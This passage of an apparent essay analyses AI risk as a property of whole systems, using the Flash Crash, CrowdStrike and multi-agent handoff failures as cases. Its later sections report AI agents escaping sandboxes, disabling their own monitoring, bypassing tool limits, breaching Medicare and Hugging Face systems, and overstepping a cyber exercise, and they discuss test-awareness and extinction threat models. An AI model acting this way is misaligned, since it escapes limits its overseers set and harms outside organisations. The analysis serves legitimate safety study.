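Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, combined Perrow's theory with high reliability theory. They found some malicious intent in only eight of 92 incidents from a public database of AI failures, which suggests that most AI failures are accidents. In one incident, bots that different people had built to edit Wikipedia kept making competing edits. The count does not show how many of the incidents were system accidents, because a single biased model also counts as an incident.

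### What agents changed

AI systems are no longer limited to the tasks they were designed for, as they were when Bianchi and colleagues described them as highly specialised. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it turns the plan into an action, such as editing a file or sending a message, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. Unless the software includes an approval step, the loop can run many times before a person sees anything.

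Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. Two employees may each have an agent that edits the same calendar or code, so one agent's mistake becomes the other's starting point. Some coding tools are designed to divide a task among a team of worker agents. A company may also build a customer service agent to talk to people, then find that some customers have sent their own agents.

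Companies had nonetheless been cautious. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that by mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents from different parts of the business. When a company used several agents to deal with customers, one agent typically passed the whole request to another and stopped, which left little room for misunderstanding. These conversations with selected companies, which were not a survey, suggest that Bianchi and colleagues were right about the direction of change, but that most agents in use were still fairly loosely coupled.

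### Speed and the Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. The times and figures below come from MarketWatch's summary of their findings, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The programs involved were much simpler than today's AI models.

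The trouble began with the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows an index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and offers to buy the E-Mini had fallen by more than half since the morning.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, begin selling contracts they have just bought. The price falls by 3% |
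| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders exchange over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their own holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| By about 3:00 | Most other prices have recovered |

The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This made sense if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers, but the high-frequency traders were largely passing the same contracts back and forth. For every 1,000 contracts they exchanged, the program tried to sell about 90 more, which gave the traders more to pass on.

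A separate crisis in individual shares followed. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp fall in prices so that staff could check for errors. Pausing protects the firm that does it, but many firms paused at about the same time and withdrew their offers to buy. For some sell orders, the only offers left were placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, so shares changed hands for as little as a penny. Other trades went through at up to $100,000 a share.

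The crash fits Perrow's theory quite well, because sensible precautions combined in a way that nobody had planned. The fund probably also made a mistake in its choice of program. For an earlier sale of similar size, it used some manual trading and programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes this time. But the poor choice of program does not explain how one company's mistake disturbed more than 300 other securities within minutes.

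Markets also have a kind of slack that reactors lack, because people can undo a trade. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

### Handoffs between agents

When one agent passes work to another, the second agent often accepts it without checking. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request accurately in a sentence or two. The booking agent, used to dealing with executives at head office, guesses the missing details and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had needed to fill in a form, the blank for the departure airport would have prompted a question.

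Experiments suggest that such failures are common in teams of agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures came from poor coordination between agents, for example because one withheld information or did not ask for clarification. They also report an experiment by Barrak in which one agent made a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. If the result matches the plan, the critic may have little reason to suspect the plan.

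A mistake can also persist when there is plenty of time to correct it. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, a Claude Sonnet model, to look it up. That agent found no list and created an empty file with a suitable name, which the others took as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list, and each agent spent more than eight hours looking before a person ended the search.

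This was not tight coupling in Perrow's sense, because four days was plenty of time to correct the error. The error persisted because it was stored in the agents' memories and the shared file. Someone who corrects one agent may therefore also have to correct every record it has written and every other agent that has read those records.

### A simple model of cascades

Suppose each failure causes *m* further failures on average. The first failure causes *m* others, which cause *m*² more, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is 1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − *m*).

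| | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total number of failures | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that the first failure causes no others | 61% | 41% |
| Chance of more than 100 failures | Almost zero | About 1 in 60 |

The formula assumes that *m* stays constant, that the system never runs out of working parts, and that nobody intervenes. The percentages also assume that the number of further failures varies randomly around *m*, following a Poisson distribution. When *m* is 0.9, the most common outcome is that a failure doesn't spread, so a team could see many small failures end without spreading further and wrongly conclude that large ones cannot happen.

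The value of *m* depends on how many others receive each piece of work and how often they accept a flawed one. If an agent sends its output to three others, and each has a 30% chance of acting on a mistake, *m* is 0.9. Adding a fourth recipient raises it to 1.2. The formula no longer applies, because each failure now causes more than one other on average, and a cascade may continue until no agents are left to fail.

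Small reductions in *m* matter most when it is close to 1. Reducing *m* from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the expected total from ten failures to five, the same effect as halving the number of mistakes the agents make in the first place. In the example above, this would only require each recipient to accept 27% of mistakes instead of 30%. Reducing *m* from 0.5 to 0.4 only lowers the total from 2 to about 1.7, so in that system it may be better to spend the money on more accurate models.

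Real systems break these assumptions in ways that can make failures spread less or more than the assumptions imply. Barrak's system had only three agents, so a bad plan could spoil at most two other pieces of work. During the Flash Crash, *m* probably rose as the crisis went on, because every fall in price drove away buyers who could have absorbed the next sale.

### Shared dependence on one model or supplier

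Several parts of a system can also fail at once without the failure spreading from one to another. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The computers crashed, and many could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed.

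The airlines and hospitals failed together because they had the same supplier, not because the fault spread from one to another, so better checks on the links between them would not have helped. Backups running the same software were exposed to the same fault, an example of the common-cause failures that make backups less protective than they seem.

Thousands of organisations could depend on one AI model, as they did on CrowdStrike's software. A faulty model might be harder to notice than a faulty update. A crashed computer shows a blue screen, whereas a model that has started to leave out dose changes still produces fluent summaries. Doctors at different practices might each see one odd summary and dismiss it.

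Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Reid and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models from public rankings. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Similar training probably explains part of this, but some questions also have one tempting wrong answer that people would choose too.

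Suppose a practice asks two models the same question and trusts any answer they agree on, and each model is wrong 10% of the time. The danger depends on how often both models are wrong about the same question, which the 60% figure does not measure.

| Invented example, per 1,000 questions | Errors fall independently | Both models find the same questions hard |
|---|---|---|
| Both models are wrong | 10 | 60 |
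| They give the same wrong answer (60% of these) | 6 | 36 |

In the first case, the second model catches nearly all of the first model's 100 errors. In the other, it misses more than a third, and the practice trusts those errors more because the two models agreed.

Discussion between models can make this worse. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Weng and colleagues, who found that many leading models tend to change their answers to match those of other agents. As with a human committee, the remedy is to collect all the answers before sharing any of them.

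### Which of these risks people have seen

Two recent frameworks list ways in which interacting agents can cause harm. Reid and colleagues rely mainly on experiments and reported cases. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, used earlier research and two scenarios they constructed, one about an electricity network and one about social welfare, to identify risks to society as a whole. Their method can reveal a danger before anyone has been hurt, but it cannot show how likely it is.

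| Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents misunderstand one another at handoffs | Experiments |
| Agents treat an invented record as real | AI Village |
| An agent reveals one person's information to another | Experiments, with leaks in about 40% of summaries of meetings between several parties |
| Trading agents all react in the same way and make prices swing | Scenario, though simpler programs did something similar in the Flash Crash |
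| Agents keep energy prices high without any agreement to do so | Scenario |
| Welfare agents in effect give people a social score that nobody designed | Scenario |

Darius and colleagues also consider agents that develop their own ways of communicating. In a partial example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages through a channel that nobody meant them to have.

The observed cases have mostly been less harmful than the imagined ones. The agents in AI Village wasted time, and nobody depended on the event they were planning. These cases offer some reassurance about agents with little power, but they are weak evidence of what the same mistake would do in a system that controls electricity or money.

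### Ways to loosen the links

The simplest way to add slack is to ask a person to confirm an action. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen for a car that takes instructions through a language model. They also mention children who ordered toys through Amazon's Alexa without their parents' knowledge. Asking a parent to approve the order would have delayed it by only a few seconds. Confirmation would not work for emergency braking, where the delay is dangerous.

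Confirmation also takes up people's attention. If a team of agents proposes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer needs a minute for each, the reviewer can examine only one in ten and must approve the rest unchecked. Maas cites American Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war, who were supposed to approve the system's decisions but came to trust it by habit. The system shot down friendly aircraft. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend saving human review for actions that are unusual, serious or hard to reverse, and inserting known mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them. This advice is sensible, but it is based on what we know about tired reviewers rather than on trials with agents.

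Rate limits restrict how much a system can do in a given time. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* argues that limits like these, which cloud companies already impose, do more for safety than endlessly adjusting a model's instructions. It supports this with comparisons to banks and airlines, not with data. A limit also slows useful work, and someone has to decide where to set it.

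The Flash Crash shows how a rate limit can fail. The fund's program limited its sales to 9% of recent trading volume, but those sales helped to raise the volume and therefore the limit. A fixed limit on contracts per minute would not have had this flaw. Similarly, a company that lets agents create other agents should cap the total number running, because the total can still grow without end if the company only caps how many each agent may create.

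Circuit breakers stop a process when it shows signs of trouble. The best evidence for them comes from the same afternoon, when the E-Mini stopped falling after the five-second pause even though the fund's program kept selling for about five more minutes. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) says the pause gave people time to enter and change orders. CME runs the exchange and was praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also concluded that the pause had worked. Still, this was only one pause, and prices might have turned without it.

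The exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, but the trading firms' own pauses took away buyers while the market stayed open. An AI company could make the same mistake if it paused the agent that checks payments but not the agents that make them. It would also have to stop any worker agents that the paused agent had created, since these may otherwise keep running unsupervised.

After the crash, regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any share in the main index whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later added price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*. Bands are less disruptive than a pause because trading can continue inside them. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought a five-second pause had been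 enough in May 2010 but might be too short after major news. The right length depends on what people need to find out, and tracing an error through ten agents' records will take far more than five seconds.

Stopping is also not always safe. A market can close for a few minutes without much harm, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave some patients without records. Reid and colleagues suggest regularly saving a working version that staff can restore. This helps with files and databases, but not with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or giving a dose of medicine.

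Staged release means giving an update to a few users first and watching what happens. It would very probably have limited the CrowdStrike outage, because the fault crashed computers immediately. If the company had started with 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged release for such updates. The drawback is that most customers wait longer for an update they may need urgently, since security companies are often racing attackers.

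The method works less well for faults that are rare or slow to appear. A new model might omit a change of dose in one of every 10,000 letters. If the first stage covered 1,000 letters, there would be a 90% chance that the supplier would see no such omission and go on to the next stage. Faults caused by interactions between agents can also stay hidden until many customers have the new version, because until then it deals mostly with agents running the old one.

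Maas recommends using a variety of models so that one fault does not affect everything, as do Reid and colleagues. An organisation that does this has to test and maintain several models, some of which will be worse than the best one available. It also has more connections to understand, so it may become less dependent on one supplier but make the system more complex. Darius and colleagues include a scenario in which differences between agents make a market chaotic.

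The evidence for variety is mixed. CrowdStrike's fault did not affect computers that used other security software, so having several suppliers helps when the fault is in one product. It helps less when different products react alike. AI Village used models from several companies, and they all treated the list as real. In the Flash Crash, the same fall in prices triggered many trading firms' pauses, although the firms had designed them separately and used different signals. Before paying for a second model, an organisation could test both models on its own past cases and count how often they make the same mistake.

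Slowing a system down does not always make it safer. The Australian telephone company Telstra has tested agents that detect a network failure and move important services to working equipment, and requiring a person to approve each move would prolong the outage. The E-Mini's price fell by 1.7% in the 15 seconds before the pause, too little time for anyone to understand what was happening and halt trading. The exchange's safeguard worked because it was automatic and could do nothing except stop trading for five seconds.

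## The argument that AI safety belongs to whole systems

In the Flash Crash, the exchange stopped the E-Mini's fall without changing any of the trading programs. Some researchers think AI safety usually works this way, because harm depends on everything around a model as well as on the model itself. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) bases this view on decades of engineering work on automated machinery. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by examining how people misuse language models.

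### The argument in steps

Together, the two works support an argument like this:

1. A system is safe if it is free from unacceptable losses.
2. Whether a loss happens depends on the model, but also on who uses it, for what purpose and with what other protections.
3. The same model can therefore be safe in one setting and dangerous in another.
4. Facts about the model alone do not include facts about the setting, so they cannot establish that a system is safe.
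5. The model often lacks this information too, so it cannot reliably refuse harmful requests while accepting harmless ones.
6. Most defences against misuse therefore have to be outside the model.

The first four steps follow almost directly from the definition of safety. A model that leaves out changes of dose would harm nobody if a doctors' practice used it to sort hospital letters by department, but it might soon harm somebody if the practice used it to update prescriptions. The model is identical in both cases, so nobody could distinguish the safe use from the dangerous one by inspecting the model alone.

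Engineers mean much the same thing when they call safety an emergent property. Dobbe says a core assumption of their field is that nobody can make an AI system safe through the design of the model alone. The last two steps of the argument, which come from Narayanan and Kapoor, are more open to dispute.

### Harmless emails and harmful links

Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a dangerous page or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email can be ordinary: it might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to.

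Suppose one in 10,000 requests for an email like this comes from a criminal, and the criminal's request looks the same as everyone else's. However strict the developer makes the model, it will refuse about 9,999 honest people for every criminal it refuses.

The same problem arises with biological weapons and disinformation. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of not helping. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading part afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to make people hesitant about vaccines.

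They would therefore put most defences where an attack does its damage. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. A company that runs a model can also review a customer's past requests, because hundreds of requests reveal more about someone's purpose than one does.

The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests, because it is mainly about misuse. Its authors think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and models that cheat to earn rewards in training. They also think it makes sense to study the harm from bad legal or medical advice by studying models themselves. Even for misuse, they allow exceptions. One is sexual abuse images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. Another is reproducing copyrighted text that a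 model has memorised.

Their first version also listed intimate images made without a person's consent. They withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because people lose much less from that than from a ban on emails. A safeguard inside a model can therefore make sense even when the model lacks context, if the harmless uses it blocks have little value.

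### One model in two products

Anthropic sells one model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable's classifiers screen requests and block tasks such as most biology research and writing software attacks. A different Anthropic model answers the blocked requests.

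This fits the argument well, since the two products carry different risks even though they use the same model. Anthropic also gets some of the missing context by checking which organisation is asking, which a model could not work out from the request alone.

The arrangement refuses some harmless requests, a drawback the essay predicted. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as strong. If Anthropic is right, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

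### Accidents in use

Dobbe is more concerned with accidents and unfair treatment than with criminals. He takes seven lessons from the work of Leveson, the engineer who developed STAMP, and applies them to AI. The first is that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

One of his examples is predictive policing, in which police use a model to forecast where crime will happen. Developers can test the forecasts for bias, but police may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already watch closely, and those arrests become data for the next model. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but 60% of patrols go to one of them. That district produces 60% of the crime records, so the model forecasts 60% of the crime there, and police send it 60% of the patrols again. The forecasts match the records every year, so the model passes its tests and nobody discovers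 that the two districts have the same amount of crime.

In another example, a Tesla using Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a road in Florida in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that the car's control system could not identify a crossing truck, and that Autopilot's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests either improving the car's vision or restricting Autopilot to conditions in which its mistakes would not be dangerous. Improving the vision would change a component, so analysing the whole system can still lead to a change in the model.

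The Dutch childcare benefits scandal gives his argument more mixed support. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of a system that classified people by risk. Many fell into debt and lost their homes or cars. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered what a false accusation would do to a family, and that they would then have seen the need for a proper way to contest one. That is convincing, and no test of the algorithm's accuracy would have revealed that need. But he also reports that the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income, which an examination of the algorithms themselves could have revealed.

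Dobbe warns that it is naive to expect methods from older industries to transfer easily to AI, because AI is so flexible and fails in so many ways. These methods may be most useful for showing when not to use AI at all. He also calls large language models "unsafe by design", because developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. This judgement covers a type of model in almost any setting, so Dobbe evidently thinks that facts about models can matter a great deal.

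### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The slogan that safety is not a property of models could mean any of these:

- Facts about a model alone never establish that a system is safe.
- Facts about a model matter little for safety.
- Most safeguards belong outside the model.

Someone can accept the claim about what facts about a model can establish and reject the other two. For example, nobody can call a medicine safe without knowing the dose, the patient and what else the patient takes. But if a batch of tablets contains a poison, that fact about the tablets still matters a great deal, and the factory is the best place to deal with it. Doctors could instead watch every patient for symptoms, but this would cost far more and protect fewer people.

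Facts about a model can also show that a system is dangerous, even when they cannot show that it is safe. If a model invents doses in half its summaries, an evaluator can tell without visiting a medical practice that the model should not update prescriptions there.

The word "never" is also a little too strong, because a model that adds nothing to what people can already do is safe enough almost anywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this when they recommend measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. In 2024 they reported that openly released models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent.

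The 2024 judgement about software flaws would be hard to repeat for today's leading models. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws in one of Anthropic's tests. This does not show that the judgement was wrong, because Anthropic does not release Mythos openly. But if the answer has changed since 2024, it has changed largely because models have improved, which could not happen if facts about models mattered little.

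Whether most safeguards belong outside the model depends on what each one costs and how well it works, not on how safety is defined.

### Safeguards that belong in the model

One reply is that safety is sometimes a property of the model, in the practical sense that changing the model is sometimes the best way to improve safety. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree, since they say that aligning models is not useless, but they would disagree about how often it is the best way.

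Fixing the model is attractive when many people would otherwise have to guard against the same fault. Suppose 10,000 doctors' practices use a model that leaves out changes of dose, and each spends an extra hour a week checking for them. If the supplier spent 10,000 hours correcting the model and this made the checks unnecessary, the practices would save that much time in a single week. But they would save it only if they knew the fault was gone.

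Safeguards around a model can also disappear when someone else runs it. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, which leaves only the safeguards trained into the model. Users can weaken those too by retraining the model to remove its refusals.

AI agents have also weakened the claim that models lack context. A chatbot that writes one phishing email has no access to the page it links to. But an agent that designs a fake login page, writes the email and collects the passwords has most of the plan in its context, and could refuse without turning away honest customers. Criminals could still divide the work among several accounts or models, so missing context is still a problem, though a smaller one than in 2024.

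Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society. For example, because any photograph might now be artificial, everyone has to judge evidence more carefully, including people who never use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of this burden, but say the law has no way to make them.

### When the agent's own behaviour matters most

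In the phishing example, a criminal decides what to do and the model helps, but a capable agent makes many of the decisions itself, so its own tendencies may affect the outcome more than the setting does. It may also get around its safeguards, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did when they found ways out of their sandboxes.

Anthropic tested this tendency by putting models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec reports that, in results published in November 2026, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

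The Durham researchers compared two ways of organising work around the same machinery. Anthropic's test instead changed the model and kept its surroundings the same, and the rate fell to less than a twelfth of its original value. This is good evidence against the claim that facts about models matter little.

The setting can make as large a difference. In the Hugging Face case, ChatGPT's instructions and software had a hundredfold effect. The two results come from different models and different tests, so we can't tell from them whether the model or the setting matters more in general.

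The question of whether the agent or the sandbox contributes more to breaches may have no answer, because the breach rate is how often an agent tries to leave its sandbox multiplied by how often the sandbox fails to stop it. It is like asking whether a field's area is due mainly to its length or its width. The table combines Anthropic's rates with invented figures for stronger sandboxes.

| Breaches per 1,000 scenarios | Sandbox stops none | Stops 90% | Stops 99% |
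|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 390 | 39 | 3.9 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 31 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

A developer could cut breaches from 39 to about three or four by improving either the model or the sandbox, and would do best to improve both.

The table is based on the assumption that a sandbox is equally strong against every model, which is often untrue. Suppose each attempt to escape a sandbox has an independent 1% chance of success. An agent that makes 100 attempts then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. A sandbox that looks strong against an agent that gives up easily may be weak against a persistent one, so its strength depends partly on the agent.

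This is a serious problem for anyone who would leave the model alone and rely on the barriers around it. But it is also a claim about how the model and those barriers interact, which is what systems theorists tell people to study. Ignoring the sandbox would make no sense either, since a persistent agent is most dangerous where the sandbox has gaps.

Companies have seen agents get round restrictions outside tests of this kind. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that agents had weakened some of OpenAI's safety monitoring. Anthropic has found rare cases of a model getting round its safeguards to finish a user's task.

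Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the effects were minimal. When similar behaviour appears on unrelated websites, the model is a likely common cause. But these are only the cases that Anthropic found and chose to describe, so they do not show how often Claude respects the restrictions it meets.

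### Whether the improvement is real

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Anthropic used automated audits to look for signs inside its models that this recognition had influenced a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) notes that the audits found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour.

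Recognising tests could have had a small or large effect on the sandbox result. If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43% of the sandbox scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, its rate in the remaining scenarios would be 5.4%, still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. But the model may have been most suspicious where leaving was easiest, and without that suspicion it might have left in many of those scenarios. The result for Opus 5.5 is somewhat reassuring, because recognising tests affected its choices less often and it did almost as well in the sandbox.

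Safeguards become more important when nobody can be sure about a model's tendencies, but they may also be least dependable when those tendencies are bad. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about its models and the safeguards around them. It concludes that the safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe caused by misalignment that is already known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one caused by misalignment that is unknown and pervasive. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on its separate conclusion that severe misalignment of that second kind is very unlikely. It is judging its own models and safeguards, but it clearly does not think that either makes the other unnecessary.

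### The Medicare breach, explained twice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

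The breach can be explained either as misbehaviour by the model or as a failure of permissions, detection and disclosure.

| | The model misbehaved | The organisations failed |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent enter the portal? | It tended to go beyond what people had authorised | No explanation, except that agents sometimes do this |
| Why was it able to? | It was capable enough to find a way in | It had a route to the portal, and the portal did not keep it out |
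| Why did the government hear so late? | No explanation, unless the agent hid what it had done | People did not notice the breach, or noticed and did not pass it on |
| What would help next time? | Better training, or a different model | Narrower permissions, faster alerts and a duty to report |

The explanation based on the model shows why this agent needed tighter limits than other software, which an investigator who looked only at permissions would miss. Ordinary software with the same internet connection would not have entered the portal unless someone had programmed it to.

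But the government's complaint was partly about the delay, and a better-behaved model would have avoided the delay only by preventing the breach. Deciding whom to tell, and when, is a job for people. If someone had told the government in June, the breach would still have happened, but officials would have had at least two more months to find out what the agent had reached.

The two explanations are compatible as accounts of the breach itself. Either a model that stayed within its instructions or a working barrier between the agent and the portal would have prevented it. Investigators who found one cause would have no reason to stop looking for the other.

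How much blame a model deserves depends on what its instructions allowed and what it could have known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them a real connection, so part of the fault was clearly in the set-up.

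Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, with the usual safeguards against cyber misuse turned off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Internet access did not make this behaviour inevitable, since the model stayed within the exercise in the other 34 runs. Without that access, though, all nine runs would presumably have been harmless to outsiders, and the institute no longer provides it by default.

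These cases also show that prompt disclosure matters, because keeping one breach quiet can delay the discovery of others. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the announcement led the company to review its own tests, where it found three breaches. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some, and in August Anthropic discovered a fourth breach, dating from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

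What counts as the system also depends on who is defining it. OpenAI can retrain its model, limit its agents and report breaches sooner. The people who run the Medicare portal can do none of this. For them the model is part of the environment, and they can only strengthen the portal and press for earlier warnings. If "most defences belong outside the model" meant that the portal's operators should provide most of those defences, they could reasonably object that they never chose to use the agent.

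### Both sides of the argument about extinction

People who worry that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, use systems theory, and so do people who are more concerned with everyday accidents.

Kroll and colleagues reject the framing of AI safety as a matter of existential risk, and none of the six lessons they draw from past disasters depends on AI becoming more capable than people.

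Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, apply some of the same theory to human extinction. They define "prepotent" AI as technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop. People need a narrow range of temperatures, clean air and water, and complex food, whereas machines can work under the ocean or on Mars. Critch and Krueger argue that most changes on this scale would therefore kill everyone, unless someone had taken great care to prevent it.

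An AI catastrophe could come from the combination of separate projects rather than from one badly designed model. In one imagined case, a group runs a powerful AI system that manages other AI development but lacks some important ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that would supply that ability. The first system finds the algorithm, and people can no longer stop it. This would resemble one of Perrow's system accidents, because neither group planned the combination that created the danger.

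Critch and Krueger also argue that a method for making one AI obey one person would soon lead to many AIs working for many people, as others bought or copied it. They give the Flash Crash as an example of what can go wrong. If AI made the whole world complex and tightly coupled, Perrow's theory would lead people to expect catastrophic failures. But research on highly reliable organisations suggests that people can run dangerous systems for decades without a catastrophic failure. Critch and Krueger do not decide between these two views, and say they are not trying to show that extinction is likely.

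Dan Hendrycks, who also works on catastrophic AI risks, and others have drawn on Perrow and Leveson more practically. They argue that anyone trying to prevent extinction should attend to incentives, competition and safety culture as well as technical mechanisms.

Both sides can use the theory because it explains how failures combine but not how much damage they do. Anyone arguing that an accident would lead to extinction would also have to show that AI will become capable enough to threaten everyone, that its failures will spread around the world, and that people will be unable to recover. Perrow's later, more hopeful view of large networks gives some reason to doubt that failures would spread so far, though he formed it before people began connecting AI agents to so much of the world.

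Accident research is less reassuring about recovery. Its usual method is to investigate a disaster and change the system before the next one, which works only if people survive. People who take extinction seriously therefore cannot wait for it to happen to find out which theory was right, though they can still learn from smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

People who locate danger in the whole system can also reach more drastic conclusions than those who locate it in the model. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger argues that aligning AI with its users would not be enough, because safety from extinction is a common good that no company has enough reason to pay for. He imagines a system that could earn someone a billion dollars but has a one in a million chance of killing everyone, and thinks that if such systems existed, we would probably all die very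 quickly.

That depends on how many people took the gamble. If the risks were independent, about 700,000 such systems would be needed to bring the chance of extinction to 50%. Better alignment could lower the risk from each system, but it could also lead more people to use one. Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger", when AI is reliable enough to be worth selling but not reliable enough to trust. He concludes that people may need to forgo AI "to a significant extent for a long time".

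## Testing and regulating systems rather than models

If safety depends on the whole system, testing and certifying a model once is not enough. Testers would also have to assess the setting in which the model is used, such as a doctors' practice, and would need different methods to do so. The law would have to define who is responsible for what, and regulators would have to decide how to divide requirements between the few companies that train models and the many organisations that use them.

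### Three kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Testers can also study people using the model, or monitor what happens once the model is in ordinary use. The table applies each method to the practice that uses a model to summarise hospital letters.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: run the model on 1,000 old letters | How often a summary leaves out a change of dose | Whether a doctor would notice |
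| Study with users: 50 doctors work with and without summaries | Whether doctors catch omissions, and whether summaries make them less careful | Rare harms, slow changes in habits, and how doctors work when nobody is watching |
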